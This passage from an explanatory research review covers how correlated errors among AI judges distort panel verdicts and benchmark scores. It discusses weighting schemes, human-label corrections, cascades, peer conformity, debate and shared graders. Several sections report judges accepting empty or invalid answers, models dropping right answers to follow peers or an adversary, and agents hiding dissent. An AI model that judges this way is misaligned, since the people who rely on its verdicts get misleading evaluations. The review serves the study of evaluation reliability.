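| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 97% | 67% |

A prompt that stopped the second panel from responding to the cue would raise the accuracy of its majority vote from 78% to 83%, the same as for nine independent judges. Replacing some of its members with judges that don't respond to the cue would also help. Neither change would help the first panel if the new judges also did poorly on the hard items. That panel needs judges that are more accurate on those items. If a reference text raised each judge's accuracy on them from 40% to 60%, the majority would be right on 87% of all items.

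Unanimous verdicts are also much less trustworthy when the judges follow a common cue. If the judges' errors are linked only because they find the same items hard, they usually split on those items, so a unanimous verdict is nearly always right. Judges who follow a common cue all make the same mistake when it misleads them, and a third of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, even though their majority vote is right more often than the first panel's.

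### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Choosing a remedy requires separating difficulty from shared faults, and the result depends on whether difficulty is measured in people or in models. Kohli measured it by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. Difficulty then explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall on MNLI when divided into three levels, and 13.5% when divided into ten. Jo and colleagues inferred difficulty from the models' failures, and it explained most of the correlation.

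Even setting aside the different tests involved, these results are less contradictory than they look. If people find an item easy but every model misreads it in the same way, Kohli's method counts this as a shared error, while Jo and colleagues' method counts it as a hard item. Human disagreement probably understates difficulty because it is only a rough guide to what is hard for a model, while model failures overstate it because they include every fault the models have in common. The true difficulty should lie somewhere in the wide range between the two.

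Numerical estimates help a little in separating the two explanations, because they can be too high or too low. A hard question should make estimates scatter more widely, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why they would all miss in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on models that made Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. On average, two models' typical errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not noticeably more correlated than others. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the average error by only about 5%, so wrong reference answers were not the main cause.

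That leaves two possible explanations, which are that the models learned from similar text or that something in the questions is misleading. Misleading questions might have led people to make the same errors, so a comparison with human answers would help distinguish the two.

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared models with human readers on a task without right answers, picking out sentences from a text. Some sentences stand out to everyone, and the agreement between readers shows how much similarity this alone produces. Two readers scored about 0.04 on the paper's scale, as did pairs of the smallest models. Two models from 2024 scored 0.056, and two from 2026 scored 0.178, more than four times the human level. Newer models also agreed more with readers than older ones did, but no more than readers agreed with each other.

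The researchers could not identify what the newer models had in common. After controlling for sentence length and position, they found that none of eleven surface features separated the sentences only models chose from those only readers chose. They also warned that many human baselines are weaker than they seem, because paid annotators given the model's instructions are in effect following its prompt. Choosing sentences differs from grading answers, but neither faulty answer keys nor hard questions can explain this result. It suggests that the trend Goel and colleagues saw in older models has continued.

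## Correcting correlated verdicts with statistics and human labels

A majority vote gives every judge equal weight, even a judge that only repeats another. Suppose judges A and B always vote alike and are each right 70% of the time, while judge C errs independently of them and is right 75% of the time. Suppose also that good and bad answers are equally common and that each judge is equally accurate on both. Whenever C disagrees with A and B, they outvote it.

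The correct way to combine independent pieces of evidence is to add their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that a verdict is right. A and B together count as one piece of evidence with a 70% chance of being right, worth ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. C's verdict has a 75% chance of being right and is worth ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, so it should outweigh theirs. Counting A and B separately would give them 1.69 and reverse the decision.

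C disagrees with the other two on 40% of the answers and is right on 56% of those. Following C therefore raises the panel's accuracy from 70% to 75%. If A and B had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on 80.5% of the answers. Better weighting recovers about half of this loss. It can't recover the rest because B adds no information.

### Learning judges' accuracy from their votes

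Setting these weights requires knowing how accurate the judges are and which of them vote alike. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating accuracy without reference answers. In its usual form, it first treats the majority verdict on each answer as the truth and scores every judge against it. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is good, giving more weight to judges with better scores, and rescores the judges against those probabilities. It repeats these last two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

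The method estimates two rates for each judge: α, the share of good answers it accepts, and β, the share of bad answers it rejects. Switching the judge's vote from "reject" to "accept" then changes the log-odds that the answer is good by

weight = ln[αβ / ((1 − α)(1 − β))].

A judge that accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 60% of bad ones has a weight of ln(0.54/0.04), or 2.6.

Dawid and Skene assumed that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed, so their method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy. In the example above, A and B always form the majority, so the method estimates their accuracy at 100%. C agrees with them on 60% of the answers, so its estimated accuracy is 60%. The next round gives A and B full weight, and the estimates don't change after that. A different starting point would not help, because two independent judges can agree on every answer only if both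 are always right or both are always wrong. The method therefore assigns complete certainty to verdicts that are right 70% of the time.

Real judges are less extreme, and the results are mixed. Kohli found that Dawid–Skene made the combined verdicts of nine judges more accurate on one task and less accurate on another. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with majority voting on six datasets, using panels of 11 to 20 small models. Dawid–Skene was more accurate on three, by up to 10 points, and less accurate on the other three. On two datasets of paired chatbot replies, its accuracy was about 55%, compared with 70% for majority voting.

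### Estimating the links between judges

A natural improvement is to estimate how judges are linked as well as how accurate they are. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this with the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets. Let Jⱼ be 1 if judge j accepts an answer and 0 if it doesn't. For answers of one kind (good or bad), the probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to

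exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ).

The first sum runs over the judges and the second over pairs of judges. The number hⱼ reflects how readily judge j accepts, and Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to accept the same answers. Like Dawid–Skene, the method needs no human labels. It alternates between estimating which answers are good and refitting h and W.

The best verdict comes from comparing the probability of the judges' votes if the answer is good with their probability if it is bad. When the dependence between judges is the same in both cases, the terms for pairs of judges cancel, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence.

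When the links between judges depend on whether the answer is good, the pair terms remain and a weighted vote is no longer the best rule. Suppose two judges each accept half of the good answers and half of the bad ones, but they always agree about bad answers and always disagree about good ones. One judge's vote gives no information about whether an answer is good, but with both votes we can classify every answer correctly by accepting those on which the judges disagree. No weighted vote can do this, because the rule has to reject an answer both when the two judges accept it and when they both reject it.

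Balasubramanian and colleagues proved that ignoring correlation between judges can cause errors that remain however many judges join the panel, even if every judge is better than chance. Suppose the panel is very large and half the answers are good. On bad answers, 70% of the judges vote to reject. On nine in ten good answers, 90% vote to accept, but on the rest, 90% vote to reject. A weighted vote wrongly rejects those remaining good answers, which make up 5% of all answers. A rule that accepts an answer whenever the panel splits 90–10, in either direction, makes almost no errors.

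The proof assumes that the rule's user knows this pattern. Someone who sees only the votes would find a small group of answers that 90% of judges reject, and could reasonably conclude that they are the worst. The Ising model can identify them as good only because of what it assumes about how votes cluster. The researchers also acknowledge that their theory covers the ideal rule but not yet the procedure that estimates it from data.

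Ignoring correlation between judges can badly distort the estimate for a single item while lowering average accuracy only slightly. In a constructed example with three judges, one pattern of votes implies a 3.8% chance that the correct label is 1. A calculation that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes the judges err independently puts that chance at 96.8%. This pattern appears on only about one item in 400. Across all patterns, the calculation that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best rule.

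The gains on real data were larger. Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, decided whether a passage answered a question, whether an online comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was accurate.

| Accuracy | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, links may differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
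| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These comparisons are with other voting rules, not with the best single judge, which beat Kohli's panel on most tasks. The researchers also hand-tuned the methods' settings for the best performance, which may favour the more complicated methods.

The full Ising model is more flexible, but it also has more parameters to estimate. With six judges it has 43, against 13 for Dawid–Skene, and with ten judges it has 111. Balasubramanian and colleagues presented newer results, with about ten judges, at the machine-learning conference ICML. The full model was still ahead on relevance and toxicity, but on summaries, with only about 1,100 items, the simpler Ising model was slightly better (80.6% against 80.1%).

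The estimated links also help explain why choosing judges from different developers improved Kohli's panel so little. On toxicity, links between models from the same developer (0.44 to 0.57) were clearly stronger than links across developers (0.30). On relevance, they were only slightly stronger (0.40 to 0.48, against 0.38).

### Separating quality from length and style

The Ising model describes which judges vote together, but not why. Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, treats each score as a mixture of the answer's real quality and other hidden factors, such as length or style, that influence many judges at once. It measures how each pair of judges' scores vary together with the other judges' scores held constant, then splits this pattern into direct links between particular judges and a few factors shared across the panel. It assumes the strongest factor is quality and weights the judges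 by how closely their scores follow it.

A second version handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them and works out the hidden factors from how the three groups' verdicts vary together.

CARE had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest improvement over majority voting that the researchers highlight is 26.8%, on a set of chatbot answers called UltraFeedback. But majority voting is a poor way to combine numerical scores, and a plain average does better on that dataset. CARE's improvement over the average was about 9%.

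One of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets with yes-or-no labels or preferences. But choosing the wrong version could give less accurate results than a simple majority vote. On a set of Reddit replies, the second version was right 69.5% of the time, the majority vote 62.6%, and the first version 54.3%.

The more serious risk is CARE's assumption that the strongest common factor is quality. When Zhao and colleagues applied CARE to reviews of scientific papers, one of the other factors correlated with review length at 0.49. If the judges had rewarded length more strongly than quality, CARE would have measured length instead of quality and given the most weight to the most biased judges. The researchers suggest checking the factors against a small set of human ratings, or choosing the factor that affects competent judges most evenly. The second option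 fails if all the judges favor long answers equally.

In a test with empty answers, CARE corrected only some of the judges' errors. The judges were given the right answer and had to grade responses that contained only a stock phrase or a punctuation mark. A majority vote accepted between 44% and 67% of these responses, depending on the text. CARE accepted none of the responses consisting of "Thought process:" or a semicolon, but still accepted 37% to 50% of the other four kinds.

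### Fourteen judges that accepted bad answers

Judges that are too lenient in the same way pose a harder problem, because their agreement looks like confirmation. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the programs, and the same fourteen judged whether each piece was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

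Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% a program would score by accepting everything.

Leniency also hides differences between models. Valid comments made up 86.5% of GPT-4's feedback and 95.4% of Claude 3 Opus's, a gap of 8.9 points. The same judge would put these shares at 93.2% and 95.0%. Such a judge multiplies every gap by α + β − 1, which here is 0.21.

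Majority voting could not fix this, because if each judge accepts three-quarters of the invalid feedback, a majority will usually accept it too. The majority rule rejected an item unless at least eight of the fourteen judges accepted it. Under that rule, independent judges with a 25% rejection rate would have rejected only about 4% of the invalid items. The real panel rejected 19%, so correlation slightly helped the majority vote.

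Jain and colleagues did better by letting a minority veto. When four objections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 31% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote on the same cleaned-up data. But correlation between the judges made the veto less effective, since independent judges with the same 25% rejection rate would have caught 48% of the invalid feedback.

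The fourteen judges unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid items. If their errors had been independent, they would have unanimously accepted only about 2%. They also unanimously accepted 58% of the valid items. No voting rule can separate these valid items from the unanimously accepted invalid ones, because both received identical votes.

### Correcting the score with human labels

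Jain and colleagues' other approach was to leave the individual verdicts alone and correct the overall score. If a model's true share of valid feedback is g, a judge will accept a share

P = gα + (1 − g)(1 − β).

The researchers fitted this equation to all 196 combinations of judge and model, using human labels for some of the models to estimate the judges' error rates. They could then estimate g for a new model from the judges' verdicts alone.

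Without any human labels, the estimates were off by as much as 15.8 points, worse than the veto, because the equation has more than one solution. Acceptance rates of 93.2% and 95.0% are equally consistent with a lenient judge and models with true shares of 86.5% and 95.4%, and with a perfect judge and true shares of 93.2% and 95.0%. Adding judges does not remove the ambiguity, because changing every judge's error rates can, within limits, offset a different set of assumed shares.

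Human labels for one model made the regression about as accurate as the veto, and labels for five reduced its error to 1.2 points. The comparison slightly favors the regression, because fitting it on five of the six labelled models left only one for testing each time. The 1.2 is therefore an average of single-model errors, while the veto's 2.8 is its largest error on any of the six. The veto also had an advantage, since the researchers chose its threshold with the help of human labels for the same six models.

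The regression is accurate only if each judge has the same error rates for every model. If a judge rejects 25% of bad answers from the labelled models but only 20% from a new one, the regression estimates the new model's share of good answers at 94.3% when the true share is 92.5%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons between models are fragile for this reason. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, which is evidence that error rates do differ between models. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts, but allows error rates to vary across kinds of output.

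Developers can remove some leniency by changing the judge's prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that the mix of "accept" and "reject" examples in a judge's prompt could inflate scores but not lower them, and that balancing the examples removed the inflation. If every judge on a panel used the same unbalanced prompt, they could all share this bias, and fixing the prompt would help them all. The experiment covered only one judge and one model, and balancing did not make the judge's individual verdicts reliable, so the researchers still recommend checking verdicts against human judgments.

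### At most half the human labels

The safest correction does not assume that error rates carry over from one model to another. Suppose a judge accepts 94% of 10,000 answers from a new model. On 200 answers that people have also checked, the judge accepts 95% and the people accept 93%. The judge's acceptance rate appears to be two points too high, so the corrected score is 92%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right score on average however biased the judge is. A refined version relies less on the judge when its verdicts are uninformative.

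Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many human labels any such correction can save. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels on the same answers. Even with unlimited free verdicts, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. They proved that no unbiased method can do better when verdicts are yes or no and people label a random sample. They also proved that if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The judge then at most doubles the value of the human labels, which means it saves at most half of them.

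The saving is often much smaller because it depends on which mistakes the judge makes. Suppose 90 of a model's 100 answers are good, and a judge grades 10 of the 100 wrongly.

| The judge's ten mistakes | Value of 100 human labels with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|
| Accepts all ten bad answers | 100 |
| Accepts five bad answers and rejects five good ones | 125 |
| Rejects ten good answers | 180 |

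All three judges are 90% accurate, but the one that accepts everything is useless. A judge as lenient as those in Jain and colleagues' study is little better. If 92.5% of the feedback is valid, 100 human labels combined with unlimited verdicts from such a judge would be only as informative as about 106 human labels. The regression can score a new model without new labels only because it assumes the judges' error rates stay the same.

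Using such a judge without correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and the judge answers 80 correctly. Model A answers those 80 and 5 more correctly, and model B answers those 80 and 10 more correctly. The judge marks a model down whenever the model is right and the judge is wrong, so A scores 95 and B scores 90. Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking is always reversed when the models correctly answer every question the judge does and more.

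They tested the limit with models from 2023 and 2024. The gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two when GPT-4 judged chatbot replies, and also on MMLU's exam questions, except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, and the gain slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. The models are old, but the theorem does not depend on which models are used.

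This limit holds only if the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. If checking an answer is much easier than producing it, the judge can save more human labels. With the refined correction, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label worth up to four. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise found that a corrected judge can give more precise scores than human labels alone, particularly when the judge is accurate and the model is right about half the time. The limit also applies to a panel, since its combined verdict can be treated as a single judge's. Better voting can overcome the limit only by making the panel more accurate than the model it grades.

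### Which answers people should check

Judges' votes alone can be enough to correct for unequal accuracy, or for a few judges that repeat each other, if the rest of the panel is reasonably accurate. Detecting a mistake that every judge makes requires information from outside the panel, such as human labels, a test that runs the code, or a reliable reference text. A small labelled sample can correct a model's overall score, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked verdicts are wrong.

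It also matters which answers people label. To save effort, Jain and colleagues suggest labeling those on which judges disagree most. That would help with contested cases, but it would miss the invalid feedback that all fourteen judges accepted. By their figures, a person who checked 100 unanimously accepted items at random would expect to find three or four invalid ones.

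## What happens when AI judges see each other's verdicts

The AI judges described so far never saw each other's verdicts. Some evaluation systems deliberately show a judge what other judges decided, or have several judges discuss an answer before voting, in the hope that one will catch another's mistake. A judge in such a system is like a pollster who reads rival polls before publishing.

### How two verdicts can decide for nine judges

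In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how people who only want to be right can still end up copying each other, an outcome known as an information cascade. Nobody in these models has a reputation to protect, unlike the pollster who hides an unusual result.

Suppose nine judges decide in turn whether to accept an answer, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each judge's own reading of the answer (its private signal) is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge sees all the earlier verdicts but not the readings behind them. The answer is in fact bad, and the judges proceed as follows:

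- Judge 1 misreads the answer as good and accepts it.
- Judge 2 also misreads it and accepts it.
- Judge 3 correctly reads it as bad. But the two earlier verdicts reveal two favourable readings, which outweigh one unfavourable reading, so judge 3 accepts it too.
- Judge 4 knows that judge 3 would have accepted the answer whatever its own reading, so the third verdict adds no information. Judge 4 therefore faces the same choice as judge 3 and also accepts.

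The remaining five judges do the same. The panel accepts the answer 9–0, although on average about five of the nine readings were correct.

The first two judges are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, assuming that a judge follows its own reading when the evidence is evenly balanced. Their verdicts then cancel out, and the next two judges start afresh. The chance that a cascade settles on the wrong verdict is therefore

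0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.16.

When judges vote in turn and see earlier verdicts, the group is wrong about 16% of the time, however many judges join. Nine independent judges would be wrong about 10% of the time, and twenty-five less than 2%. Unanimity is also much weaker evidence that the answer is right in a cascade. Nine judges voting in turn are unanimous on 58% of answers and wrong on 16% of those, whereas a unanimous verdict from nine independent judges would be wrong about once in 2,000 cases.

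Accuracy falls because later judges see earlier judges' verdicts but not the evidence behind them. If every judge also reported the judgment it formed before seeing the others' verdicts, the ninth judge could be right as often as a majority of nine independent voters.

### Cascades among language models

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for cascades among agents running on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They adapted the Music Lab experiment, in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. The others worked in 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents, where each agent saw how many recommendations every song had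 already received.

Seeing the counts shifted recommendations away from the independent ones in all 13 models. In every model, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its independent appeal did. Recommendations from models designed to reason before answering shifted less.

In the original human experiment, popularity moved closer to independent appeal in the second half of 15 of the 16 worlds. The models showed no consistent correction. The comparison is loose, though, because people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics. The models could also recommend only songs they had chosen to read, so the counts affected which songs they read as well as how they judged them. A panel in which every judge grades every answer would not have this selection problem.

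Testing a judge without showing it other judges' verdicts may not reveal whether it would follow them. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that measurements of a single agent could be used to predict how posts would spread through a network, but only if they included how the agent responded to the number of contacts who had already shared the post.

### How often models abandon right answers

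Most conformity experiments use scripted peers so researchers can control what the model sees. In the BenchForm study, *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), six peers all gave the same wrong answer to a reasoning question before the model replied. The researchers tested 11 models on 3,299 questions. The largest models from five families abandoned, on average, 23.5% of the answers they had got right alone, ranging from 10.0% for Llama3.1-405B to 39.7% for Gemma2-27B. The small Qwen2-7B abandoned 95.3%.

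The average rose to 31.3% when the peers had answered correctly in earlier rounds, and to 47.2% when they had been wrong earlier and then gave the right answer. Weng and colleagues count both as conformity, but in the second case the model drops a right answer when its peers give the same one. It is hardly deferring to them, and may be discounting their answers because they were wrong earlier.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) varied the number of peers and how the peers spoke. They tested 23 openly available models on general knowledge (MMLU), hard science (GPQA) and factual recall (SimpleQA). The table shows the percentage of initially right answers that the models replaced with the peers' wrong answer.

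| Peers shown | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Wrong majority, one right dissenter | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong peers, answers only | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong peers, expressing certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong peers, giving a brief reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Peers who expressed certainty were less persuasive than those who only stated an answer. Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses. But of the answers that models kept when one peer disagreed, they still abandoned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when four peers disagreed.

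A judge can be right to give way to four peers that disagree with it. If all five are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and judge independently, the one that disagrees with the other four has only about a 7% chance of being right. If the four are copies of one judge, its chance is 50%. How much a judge should defer therefore depends on how correlated its peers are, and even judges with no contact can be highly correlated, as Kohli's nine were.

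Deferring to peers is sometimes right, so a fair test also measures how often correct peers lead a model to fix a wrong answer. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, when the group unanimously gave the right answer, models corrected 59.6% of their wrong answers on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA. These rates are all higher than those at which wrong groups misled the models.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), which tested four small models with six peers, reached the opposite conclusion. When the peers were unanimously wrong rather than divided, the share of right answers the models abandoned rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When the peers were unanimously right, the share of wrong answers the models corrected rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

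Much of that difference comes from the comparison group. In the divided group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer had the most votes. With unanimous peers, the gap is only 62.9% against 51.5%, and the questions a model initially gets wrong are probably harder. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, almost always followed the group, whether the group was right or wrong, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones.

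### What reduced conformity

Instructions to resist the group usually make a model reject good advice too. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompts that asked for an immediate answer, including one that told the model to reflect and one that gave it an independent persona. With the reflection prompt, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on MMLU but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. In the BenchForm study, a similar prompt made Llama3-70B less likely to follow peers who had earlier been right, but made Qwen2-72B more likely to follow them.

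Models did better on subjects where they could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, when they worked through the problem before answering. They kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Reasoning had no clear effect on MMLU subjects that depend mainly on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing a similar pattern across datasets, so the result needs confirming on new data. The result makes sense, though, because a derivation gives the model evidence that did not come from its peers.

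Newer judges may also be less easily swayed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a "bandwagon" test, in which a cue about majority opinion favours the worse of two responses. After allowing for chance, the cue clearly changed more than five verdicts per 100 for one of two language-model judges from 2024, but for none of five from 2026. This is encouraging, but a cue about what most people prefer is weaker than individual verdicts from a group of named judges.

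### Telling reasons from numbers

A judge that changes its verdict after reading other judges' verdicts may have found a good argument, deferred to the majority, or merely repeated text from its prompt. The final verdict looks the same in each case, so an experiment has to change these influences one at a time to tell them apart.

As a control for peer influence, Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, showed six models a wrong answer without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their right answers, compared with 10.3% when the researchers simply asked the question again. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts increased the effect, but attributing it to ordinary people did not reliably increase it. Much of what looks like deference to a group may therefore be a response to seeing an answer in the prompt.

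Researchers can isolate the effect of the number of peers by adding peers who give no reasons. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment on MMLU, going from one such peer to four doubled the share of answers that models abandoned. Adding a one-line reason raised the share by only another 2.1 points. Good reasons cannot explain the doubling, because the peers in that comparison gave none.

The reasons that change a model's answer may not be good ones. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes a case in which several peers gave correct one-sentence explanations and one adversary argued for a wrong answer in five sentences. The model sided with the adversary and repeated its wording.

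A better test would keep the number of peers and the length of their arguments fixed, and vary only whether the arguments are sound. A judge that responds to good reasons should change its verdict more often when the arguments are sound, while one that defers to the number of peers should change it equally often either way. Researchers could also have several peers repeat one argument word for word. Repetition adds no evidence, so any additional changes in verdict would come from the number of peers or from the repeated text.

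### Judges that debate before voting

Discussion can improve accuracy. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) reports that ChatEval, a system in which judges with different roles debate, improved correlation with human judgements by about 10–16% over a single judge. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) tested models on answering questions rather than judging answers. Pairs that exchanged one round of feedback beat the same models working alone in 19 of 21 settings.

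Other results are less favourable to debate. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct, and no debate did better than its strongest member. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model judge two responses and another criticise the verdict. They then measured how often the verdict stayed the same after they added a statement that most people preferred one response. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, it stayed the same 74.6% of the time before debate and 66.7% after the first exchange. Some of this drop may be noise, since repeating a debate with the same prompt can produce a different result. Debate also made verdicts more sensitive to the order and length of the responses.

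Whether discussion helps may depend on whether members who disagree speak up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its view with probability c, and an agent that hides its view comes to adopt the majority's with probability a. Let γ be the net rate at which open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the share who are right is multiplied in each round by

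1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The minority grows only if this number is above 1, which requires c to be below γ / (γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 0.55. If agents hide 40% of their disagreements, the correct minority grows by 16% in the first rounds, but if they hide 70%, it shrinks by 17%.

To estimate c, the researchers compared each agent's public statement with its answer to a private query. They tested nine models on tasks where agents had to pool their different clues to find the answer. Discussion helped less as hidden disagreement rose above the threshold, and it helped more when agents were told to answer honestly. Turning reasoning off also made discussion more helpful, because reasoning models more often adopted the majority's answer privately as well as publicly. The pattern held on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a third. Forcing agents to state their private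 answers increased the benefit of discussion for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini.

These tasks favour discussion because no agent starts with all the clues. AI judges usually all read the same answer and instructions, so they have less to tell each other, though one may still notice an error that the others missed.

Discussion can make a group's unanimous answers less reliable even as it increases the number that are right. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave groups of five GPT-4o-mini agents difficult multiple-choice questions and counted a group as right only if all five agents chose the right answer. Agents that reasoned step by step without contact were unanimous on 28% of questions and unanimously right on 23%, so about 82% of their unanimous answers were right. In the most persuasive version of the discussion, agents saw their peers' reasons, with dissenting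 views first and a note that the peers had graduate degrees. These agents were unanimous on 54% of questions and unanimously right on 29%, so about 54% of their unanimous answers were right.

Disagreement before any discussion is a useful warning that a panel's verdict may be wrong. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that mid-tier models were right about 70% of the time when their votes were unanimous and 48% when they were split. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, 2026), the minority was right in about one in four debates that ended in disagreement. Recording each judge's verdict before a panel discussion preserves this information with almost no extra work.

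## Benchmarks that share graders, answer keys and source material

High scores on five benchmarks are weaker evidence if one AI judge graded all five, if the same models helped to make the answer keys, or if the questions came from one source. A fault in the shared judge, models or source affects every benchmark that relies on it, even if the teams that built the benchmarks never saw each other's results.

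### Who does the grading

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions written by academics and other experts. OpenAI's o3-mini checks each answer against the reference answer, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 commonly rely on GPT-4 to compare chatbot replies, according to *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025). In Chatbot Arena, users choose between the replies of two anonymous models, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes.

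Physics benchmarks vary more in how they grade answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes several that grade by fixed rules. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) turned every answer into a number because an AI judge would have been an extra source of error.

| Benchmark | Content | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | OpenAI's o3-mini |
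| Arena-Hard | Chatbot replies | Usually OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Chatbot replies | Usually OpenAI's GPT-4 |
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate physics | Rules and an AI judge |
| PHYBench | Physics up to olympiad level | Rules |
| PRISM-Physics | Advanced physics | Rules |
| TheoPhysEval | Research calculations | Comparison of numbers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | Software tests |
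| SWE-Bench Pro | Longer software tasks | Software tests |
| Chatbot Arena | Chatbot replies | Users' votes |

OpenAI made all the AI judges named here. Ten benchmarks are too few to show how common shared graders are, but a shared grader can make a set of benchmarks much less informative. Suppose a grader's biases typically move a model's score by three points, in the same direction on every benchmark it grades, and each benchmark adds another three points of independent error. The errors on any two of these benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.5, and averaging five of them reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones.

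Judge prompts are also reused across benchmarks. CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory, has no public grader, so Ansari and colleagues adapted HLE's judge prompt for it. They used that prompt to regrade all six benchmarks in their audit. This makes the six easier to compare, but a quirk in the prompt would affect all of them.

Grading by rule avoids an AI judge's preferences but can mark correct answers wrong. In one PHYBench problem, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), which is the same quantity, and got no credit. When physicists examined 56 PHYBench questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, they attributed 40 to errors by the grader and only three to errors by the model.

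These faults didn't lower all scores equally. On a sample of 100 PHYBench questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After the audit removed 13 flawed questions and changed the grader, all three scored between 88% and 90%. The original 20-point gap probably came more from how the models wrote their formulas than from differences in their physics ability.

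### Answer keys that models helped to make

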